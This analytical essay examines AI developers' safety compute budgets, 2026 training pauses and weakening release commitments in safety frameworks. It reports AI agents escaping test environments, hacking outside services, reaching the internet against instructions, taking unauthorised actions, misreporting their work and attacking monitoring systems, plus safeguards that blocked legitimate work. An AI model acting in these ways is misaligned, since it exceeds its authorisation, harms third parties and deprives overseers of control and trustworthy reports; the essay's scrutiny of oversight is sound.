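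The share of compute that goes to safety may become a better measure of effort as AI does more of the research. If agents can do the work of safety researchers, a team that is short of staff can use chips to make up for it. Control of the chips also becomes more important, because a team whose request for compute is refused then loses both its experiments and its workers.

### Reserving a fraction for safety

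In 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with a large group of co-authors, called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Budgets cover salaries as well as chips, so that target isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6 per cent of research compute. But a third of research compute would be more than five times Anthropic's share.

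By Greenblatt's formula, raising the safety share from 6 to 33 per cent would slightly more than double the output of the same safety staff. Capability research would lose about 29 per cent of its compute, but its output would fall by only about 14 per cent. The safety team's proportional gain is larger because it starts with much less compute. The estimate assumes that the safety team has enough worthwhile work to double its output, which seems likely if managers keep refusing its requests for chips and less likely if it already has all the chips it can use.

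However, the easiest way for a company to reach a third is to relabel research it was already doing. It could also take the chips from its customers instead of from capability research, as the companies in Gan's model do. A rule that covers only safety allows both.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's post gives examples of what tracking compute could make possible, including reserving resources for safety work and limiting the share that AI research agents may use. Neither example appears to commit the company to a specific number.

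The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, prefers a conditional rule. Once automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk, policy would encourage companies to move chips and staff from the risky research to research that makes further automation safer or society more resilient, or to serving customers and building new applications. This avoids taking compute from research that poses little danger, but it doesn't guarantee safety researchers any compute. A company could comply just by serving more customers, which also brings in revenue.

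The period over which a company measures safety's share of computing power matters as much as the size of the share. A developer that promises safety a third of its computing power over a year could give its safety team nothing in the two weeks before a launch and make up the difference afterwards, when tests can no longer change what it releases. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the division of compute every two weeks, which would at least make such a gap visible. For a company on a fixed schedule, a smaller share provided every two weeks could protect more of the safety work than a third that may come late.

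## When the schedule itself gives way

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training runs and held back finished models for safety reasons, and neither lost its place among the leading developers. Their managers had set the dates themselves, so they could also move them. What is known about these delays comes mostly from the companies' own statements:

| What stopped | How long | Trigger | Stated cost | What resumed, and on what conditions |
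|---|---|---|---|---|
| General access to Anthropic's Mythos-class models | Until June 2026 | Anthropic's own decision | – | General access, in June |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models | 2 weeks | Hugging Face incident in July | "Great cost and delays" to research | Training, under stricter isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than 2 weeks, until 28 August | Hugging Face incident and early tests of Astra | As above | The run, under new safety and security requirements |
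| Release of OpenAI's Astra | "A certain number of weeks" | As above | – | Release, with the strongest hacking abilities limited to selected users |
| Anthropic's training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July | – | Training, with new monitoring and tighter limits on internet access |
| OpenAI's training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Up to 11 days, until 1 October | An agent reached the internet on 20 September | – | Training and internal use, with no internet access during training |
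| Release of an unnamed OpenAI model | – | Poor results in safety tests | – | – |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks, from November to January | None, chosen in advance | A "very substantial" delay in the race | Due in January, or later if Anthropic needs more time |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reports. The models were trying to do well on a cybersecurity test, for which OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards. The company had noticed warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios (2026), but it stopped training only after the breach.

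OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each job to decide whether it could safely restart. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says these measures greatly set back its research, but it doesn't say how much money or time it lost.

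Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If the supply of chips is fixed, the monitors take up about a sixth of it. Over a year, that would displace as much work as a halt of almost nine weeks, more than four times the length of the actual pause. The estimate varies a lot between jobs and doesn't cover all of OpenAI's computing, but it suggests that the incident's lasting effect was to use up chips more than time.

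OpenAI also made short pauses a routine part of training. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

### How OpenAI released Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. All OpenAI's earlier models had been a level lower (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*).

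OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements, even though Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. Altman wrote that the company needed "a little longer" to release Astra safely (The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026)).

This left OpenAI with more work than its newly secured systems could handle, and it moved safety and alignment work onto them first. (Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend.) The Superalignment team had repeatedly been refused chips in 2023 and 2024, so this was a real change in priorities, but it followed a public embarrassment and may not last once that embarrassment fades.

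The largest run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level and said its safeguards were good enough for release. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A spokesperson told Fortune that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause after the Hugging Face incident and partly because OpenAI took extra time to make the launch safe.

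Besides time, OpenAI gave up some of Astra's scope and reliability. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. By October, OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

It is unclear how much the delay improved Astra's safety. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, which must have started well before August.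 The extra weeks probably did more to improve the security of the training systems, which OpenAI rebuilt during that time.

### The September halt

During training on 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web reached the real internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It later halted all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and searched for further weaknesses, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

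News of the wider halt came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, and it no longer allows internet access when it trains its frontier models. No run can have lost more than the 11 days between the incident and the restart. The wider halt lasted only about six days if it began when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI still released two GPT-6 models on 22 September, so the incident didn't delay at least some finished products.

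Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems (KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). OpenAI had both set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it met them, and it had missed these problems. This doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, because any large computer system has undiscovered flaws, and a company that waited until it had none would never train anything.

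In the same week as the wider halt, OpenAI held back a new model whose safety tests had gone badly, raising concerns about whether it kept to what the user had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. Of all the cases in 2026, this is the closest to what safety tests are for, because the tests found a problem before release and the company moved the date. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's in London, agreed that OpenAI was right to wait, but pointed out that the company hadn't released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

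### Anthropic's unannounced pause

When OpenAI described its two-week halt on 18 August, Anthropic's position was that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AISI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, adds that Anthropic had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and, since April, had moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Those engineers would otherwise have been building features, so Anthropic cut scope as well as delaying training.

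The pause lasted several weeks between late July and the start of September, so it had almost certainly begun by the time Axios published its story. Anthropic may have meant only that it didn't need the kind of pause OpenAI had announced. Even so, the company apparently stopped some of its most important work for weeks without reporters finding out, even though it is closely watched.

### Delays to release and delays to training

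A company that holds back a finished model loses sales at once, and its customers can see that the model is late. But it can keep training the next model, and its staff can keep using the unreleased one. This kind of delay protects the public mainly from people who would misuse the model. Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class models this way until June, which did not reduce the risk that Mythos 5 would misbehave during a test a few weeks later.

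Stopping a training run barely reduces sales that month, because customers are still paying for older models. The company loses sales later, when the next model is late or weaker than planned. But a halt can prevent harm from models the company hasn't released. For example, the Hugging Face incident was caused mainly by a research model that OpenAI was using only internally.

OpenAI slowed work on Astra over hacking risks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing progress on its own model for that reason. Anthropic had earlier held back Mythos, but had not announced that it was slowing development.

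### Forced halts and chosen ones

OpenAI's halts in July and September and Anthropic's in the summer all followed incidents. They are evidence that managers will stop when something has visibly gone wrong, but this is limited reassurance, because OpenAI also had a business interest in stopping. After its models had broken into five outside services, running them in the same systems would have been a large legal and commercial risk. The breach briefly gave OpenAI a commercial reason to stop and fix a safety fault, which a nuclear plant's owner has all the time.

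OpenAI's decisions on Astra and the unnamed model were more deliberate, since neither model had caused an incident and OpenAI acted on test results. But the first announcement about Astra came within weeks of the breach, when OpenAI was already rebuilding its systems, and it might not have delayed the model over the same results in a quieter month.

Some of the pressure to slow down came from staff. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan quotes Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, who suggested that the letter had led to the summer's pauses and wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively".

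On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay to its next pretraining run. Amodei, its CEO, writes that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It would use the weeks mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files that contain everything it has learned. He says that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic will postpone the run further if it needs to, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

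### Six weeks in a close race

Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead if its nearest rival is three months behind, and more than two-thirds if the rival is two months behind. The same delay would close a smaller share of the gap with Chinese developers, between an eighth and a quarter.

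Those figures assume that the next model will be finished six weeks late, but the delay may be shorter. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, or roughly 17 per cent every six weeks. If the number of available chips grows at the same rate, a run that would have taken 16 weeks starting in November would take less than 14 starting in January, with 17 per cent more chips. Anthropic would recover more than two weeks of the delay without cutting anything, though training runs rarely speed up in exact proportion to the number of chips.

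How much ground a developer loses through a delay also depends on whether its rivals are delayed. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley observes that OpenAI had to slow down by about the same amount. OpenAI's two halts with known dates total at most 25 days, but its largest run was on hold for longer than that. If both companies lose a month, neither gains on the other. Google didn't visibly slow down, however, and kept releasing models in October and November.

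In Gan's model, a company racing alone would accept even a one-month delay only if it greatly reduced the danger. Anthropic accepted a longer delay without an agreement from its rivals. Either its managers think the extra security work is very valuable, or the delay hurts Anthropic much less than it would hurt the companies in the model. The arithmetic on chips makes the second explanation at least plausible.

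### Doubts about the six weeks

Another reader of StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asks whether the delay is "safety-washing". Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and may be about to spend its time and chips on the later stages of training anyway. If so, it would be describing an ordinary gap between runs as a sacrifice.

The effect of the delay depends heavily on how the chips were used. If Anthropic had reserved 100,000 chips for the run, six weeks would be about 100 million chip-hours, worth about $250 million at $2.50 an hour. If those chips sat idle, the company would be paying heavily for the delay. If it used them for reinforcement learning on models it already had, those models would improve faster, so the pause would slow one stage of development but speed up another. Amodei's account doesn't make clear which is closer to the truth.

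Other readers defend Anthropic. Jacob Young argues that if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, an insider would probably expose it. Afterimage thinks that a mostly fake pause would lose trust for very little gain. These are good arguments against an outright lie, but they are weaker if the announcement was true and also convenient. No employee would feel obliged to blow the whistle if the run had really been planned for November but would probably have slipped anyway. Many large projects slip, as Google's and Meta's flagship models did.

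Companies can also benefit from announcing a pause. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were said to be preparing to sell shares to the public when they disclosed their summer halts, and Amodei's essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Altman said in September that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). If a pause reassures investors and governments, the company may gain as much as it loses. The announcement alone is therefore poor evidence of sacrifice, though the pause can still be genuine.

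Anthropic probably did intend to start in November and then chose to delay. Amodei gives specific months, he commits the company to at least six weeks, and the evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to contradict him. How much the delay slows the company down is much less certain, because outsiders have neither the original plan nor a record of what the chips were used for instead.

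Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who cofounded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan in September that the summer's changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. He also thought companies should use the extra time for serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. Anthropic's six-week delay partly addresses his criticism, because it had a stated purpose and, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. But rivals couldn't have predicted it, and they can't check it before deciding whether to slow down themselves.

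In the same essay, Amodei announced a wait that is closer to what Adler wants. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Lotz describes the wait as experimental. It is shorter than the six-week delay and so far applies to one company, but Anthropic will repeat it for every such model, whether or not something has gone wrong.

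## Company promises to hold release until safety conditions are met

Managers decided on each halt of 2026 at the time, and they could have decided otherwise. With a release gate, a company decides in advance on a condition it must meet before training, internal use or release can go ahead, whatever the date. Testers then take the time they need, and the launch moves if they overrun, whereas in the 12-week plan they got only the time that earlier stages left over.

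Developers set out their conditions for release in safety frameworks, published policies that name dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each requires. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, according to the GovAI brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Companies write and can revise their own frameworks, and they mostly judge their own compliance.

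### Where pressure enters a release gate

A promise to hold back models that could help people make biological weapons starts by defining the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines it as a model that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Testers then check whether a new model can do this. If it can, the company needs safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. If the safeguards aren't good enough by launch day, the company postpones the launch.

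The word "significantly" is open to interpretation. Suppose 2 of 20 students manage to plan the main steps of making a toxin without the model, and 5 of another 20 manage it with the model's help. The model may have made success two and a half times as likely. But if it made no difference, chance would put at least five of the seven successes in the second group about one time in five. The data fit either explanation, so a manager with a launch days away could dismiss as noise a result that a more cautious colleague would treat as a warning.

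The tests can also be late or weak. Anthropic's (2026) public history of its policy includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year. The company had promised a full set of tests every three months, but it finished one set three days late because its staff were improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. Some tests had also left out basic methods, such as letting the model reason before it answered. Such tests make a model look less capable than it is, so the company may release a model it should hold back.

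Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This was reasonable, but at the company's recent pace, six months would cover seven major releases. Anthropic has since replaced the fixed interval. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

Pressure can also affect the standard for safeguards, because the company that builds them usually decides whether they are adequate. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to protect them against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from outside users. Eight days later it announced that it was applying the standard to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's reasoning may be sound,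 but outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the older standard on that date.

The same launch also shows a release condition working well. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 before establishing whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. Because the safeguards were ready, the company could be cautious without waiting for a final answer.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue, and so is among those with the most to lose from stopping a launch. As a check on this, at least 200 employees see the full risk reports, and staff can report breaches anonymously.

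A gate works only if all four of these steps work. If each step works nine times in ten, and their failures are independent, the gate works about 66 per cent of the time.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Later versions changed both the promise and its exceptions:

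| Version | If Anthropic's safeguards weren't ready | If a rival was less careful |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause | Might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | Not train or release the model | Might lower its safeguards, admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| February 2026 onwards | No general promise to pause | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |

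Anthropic's main reason for the 2026 revision was that the danger depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures by itself.

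The fear of careless rivals doesn't fully explain why Anthropic dropped the general promise. The company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and its 2024 policy already let it lower its safeguards if it arose. The argument is still serious, and Gan's model supports part of it, because rivals in the model respond only weakly when one company slows down.

Another reason was that Anthropic had found it hard to specify tests and safeguards years in advance. Its first policy treated a certain level of ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a reason to give a model stronger safeguards. By October 2024 Anthropic thought that models at that level didn't need them. Keeping strictly to the 2023 text might have delayed a model for little benefit. Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, read an early draft of the 2026 revision. He told TIME it suggested that Anthropic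 believed it had to move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

The revision also reversed what happens when nobody is sure. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic would hold back a model that lacked safeguards unless it had reason to think a rival was being reckless. Now it promises to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals:

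| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a very capable model, or will soon, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
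| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close rival is careless, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay |

The last row probably describes the industry in 2026, because the leading American companies are closely matched and know little about one another's unpublished safeguards. If Anthropic had a two-month lead and considered it significant, its promise would require a delay of at most two months. This resembles the result in Armstrong's model, where the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows.

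Anthropic is still free to do more, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Its halt in the summer and its delay to pretraining both came after it dropped the promise, so managers may pause even without a binding rule. But managers wanted those pauses, and a binding rule is meant to make them pause when they don't want to.

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, included the revision in a list of decisions that he thought conflicted with Anthropic's stated mission. He also objected that the company had added a second, weaker framework with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's public defence of both changes as a need for flexibility. Amodei also argued that Anthropic's sacrifices for safety, such as its strict biological safeguards, far outweigh the decisions Calvin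 listed.

Companies need flexibility, because some of the 2023 thresholds aged badly. But a company could keep a firm promise and let someone other than its chief executive approve exceptions. Anthropic does this in one case, requiring both the board and the trust to approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely by comparing its models' risks with those that rivals already pose.

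Anthropic replaced the promise with more public reporting. Besides publishing regular risk reports, it sets public safety goals and grades its own progress, though it calls these goals "not hard commitments". The goals may still help, because managers dislike publishing a missed target. But the biologists who raced to publish protein structures also had public quality scores, and many of them hurried anyway.

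### OpenAI's escape clause and Google's condition

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make some of their precautions depend on other companies. OpenAI's wording below dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025:

| Company | Operative words | Limits on their use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Applies only with a clear lead or equally careful rivals |
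| OpenAI | "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Four conditions, including a public announcement |
| Google DeepMind | Effective "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection" | None stated in the passage |

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has an escape clause, a provision that lets a developer relax its own safety condition. The first version, from 2023, had none. OpenAI can use the clause if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability, OpenAI's two top danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support its claim that it is.

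These conditions make the clause stricter than Anthropic's 2024 exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. "More protective" is also a low standard when the other developer is careless. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 80 per cent, OpenAI could weaken its filters to 81 per cent and still be more protective, even though the share of dangerous requests getting through would rise from 5 to 19 per cent.

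Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's procedures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept the argument that some precautions do little good unless everyone takes them. It may also apply weaker security to a model that is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

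A framework with such a clause can still delay a product, as OpenAI's did with Astra.

### How comparing risks with rivals lowers the standard

Companies that make this comparison are estimating marginal risk, the danger their model adds to what already exists. This is often sensible. For example, a chatbot that repeats a school chemistry textbook adds almost no danger, because anyone can buy the book. Williams and colleagues agree, but argue that using a rival's model as the baseline shouldn't become accepted practice without much more analysis and public discussion. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations referred to this kind of comparison, explicitly or implicitly.

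To honestly justify lowering its safeguards in response to a rival's model, a company first has to show that the model is dangerous enough. Developers find this hard even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. The company must then show that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although the rival may keep some of them secret. Lastly, it must show that lowering its own safeguards won't add much to the total danger. A mistake on any of these points can make the cut look harmless, and a company under competitive pressure is likely to err in its own favour.

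Total danger also depends on who uses which model. Suppose people make 1,000 dangerous requests a month to OpenAI and 100 to its careless rival. If OpenAI's filters stop 95 per cent and the rival's stop 80 per cent, 50 requests succeed at OpenAI and 20 at the rival, 70 in total. If OpenAI weakens its filters so that they stop only 81 per cent, 190 succeed there and the total triples to 210.

The companies answer that people OpenAI blocked would have gone to the rival anyway. Some would, but Williams and colleagues point out that would-be attackers may not know which model is most helpful, or may find the rival's model hard to use, especially if they have to run it themselves. Two models with different strengths can also help an attacker more than either could alone.

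The companies' argument is even weaker for accidents. A person who gets dangerous medical advice from a popular chatbot wasn't looking for the least careful one, so every company that lowers its safeguards puts its own users at risk. Each such company also adds to the risk that a model escapes human control. If two models each have a 1 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 per cent, and it could be higher if the models helped each other.

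The argument for relaxing safeguards in response to competitors is strongest when those competitors release open-weight models. Once people can download a capable model and remove its safeguards, a closed model of the same ability adds less danger. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about as good at breaking into networks as Claude Mythos 5, so a company could reasonably argue that safeguards against hacking on a model of that level now achieve less than they did. But a rule that accepted this argument would let the least careful open-weight developer determine when every other company may relax its safeguards.

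Williams and colleagues describe two ways the standard could fall. In one, a single developer abandons a safeguard and several others quickly follow. In the other, each company makes a small cut that it thinks acceptable, and no one adds up their effects. If each cut raised the danger by 5 per cent, ten cuts together would raise it by 63 per cent. Williams and colleagues also note that no aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it drop precautions on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

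The law may discourage companies from using the escape clause. A company that once judged a safeguard necessary and later removed it would find it harder to argue in court that it could not have foreseen the resulting harm. But the clause can weaken the promise before anyone uses it, because an employee who wants to delay a launch has a harder case to make when managers can point to a written exception.

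### The 2026 safety index and the Seoul promises

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published its latest AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels. The panel called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and three companies failed.

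The grades reflect the views of reviewers who mostly share the institute's concerns, and are based largely on public documents. Four of the companies, including all three that failed, didn't answer the institute's survey. One of them, the French developer Mistral, told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

The finding about pause commitments is easier to check than the grades because it concerns published texts. Anthropic's revisions clearly support it, as does the clause OpenAI added in 2025. Google's case is less clear, since it added an explicit condition in February 2025 and removed it seven months later. Only companies that had promised to pause could be faulted for weakening their promises, which may be why the top-ranked company is one of the four that the reviewers criticised.

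The same four companies had also made a promise to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Ten of the 16 appear in the count Williams and colleagues made eight months after the deadline. The other six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

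Most of the signatories published something, and the Seoul summit probably encouraged some to do so sooner. The rest of the promise is harder to keep. Anthropic's current policy contains no general commitment to stop, which is difficult to reconcile with a pledge not to develop a model whose risks it can't contain. The Seoul promises were voluntary, and the governments set no penalty for breaking them.

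### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's policy threshold for models that automate AI research had its first real test in November 2026. The company set the threshold because such models could make every other danger arrive faster. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and AI's own contribution is plausibly a substantial cause.

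Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their methods 3 times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised the threshold again in July, when it said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

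The company and outside reviewers reached different conclusions over the year:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't cross an earlier version of the threshold, but ruling this out is "increasingly difficult" |
| 8 May | METR | Anthropic's February risk report doesn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research |
| Early November | Anthropic | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
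| 5 November | METR | Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hasn't met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic | The company has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models |

In its May review, METR (2026) objected to a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. The sample was small and the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

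METR's later reviewers had much more information. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic took almost four months to announce it, enough time for four major releases at its recent pace.

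METR's measurement was too imprecise to show whether or when the threshold was crossed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of exactly double falls in the middle of that range, so a company could deny that it had crossed the threshold or say that it had crossed it months ago, depending on whether it wanted to keep going or be cautious. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

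Readers can't check much of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, since publishing research secrets could intensify the race. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though the company removed nothing.

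On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. The system card for Mythos 5.2, which covers that model's safety tests, is dated the day before. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's expected progress. It may also matter that a company can face legal claims for misleading investors but not for breaking most of its voluntary policy.

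Meeting the threshold didn't automatically stop anything. Anthropic's plan for this level includes ambitious security projects, detailed logs of its AI development and regular checks of its models' behaviour. If Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold and publishes a heavily redacted risk report on that model, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. The policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are equally careful, and in November probably neither was true. The delay to pretraining that Anthropic announced 20 days later may have been a response, but the policy doesn't seem to have required it.

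In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back its models unless specified safeguards were in place. Within nine months, the company reached one of its most serious danger levels, at which the old policy would have required those safeguards. This is the clearest sign of what the revision changed, though Anthropic may have had good safeguards by then, in which case the old policy would also have let it continue.

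### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's new 14-day wait addresses the same danger by delaying the use of a new frontier model to build more capable ones. Unlike the research threshold, this rule doesn't require an estimate of how fast AI is progressing, and a fixed number of days is much harder to dispute than a range of 1.3 to 3. Someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier.

The progress lost by waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up research. If it makes research 10 per cent faster than the previous model did, a 14-day wait loses about a day and a half of progress. If it doubles the speed, the company loses 14 days' worth. The rule therefore slows research only a little while each model is slightly better than the last, and slows it most when a model accelerates research sharply. Safety testers most need the time in that situation, but managers will also be most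 tempted to make an exception.

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the rule as setting a two-week waiting period but no result that the model must achieve. A full gate would keep the model out of capability research until it had passed its tests, even if that took 30 days. The two-week wait is also shorter than the 20 business days that the European code lists as appropriate for most tests. The proposal by annawang is stricter in that it would allow only safety tests during the wait.

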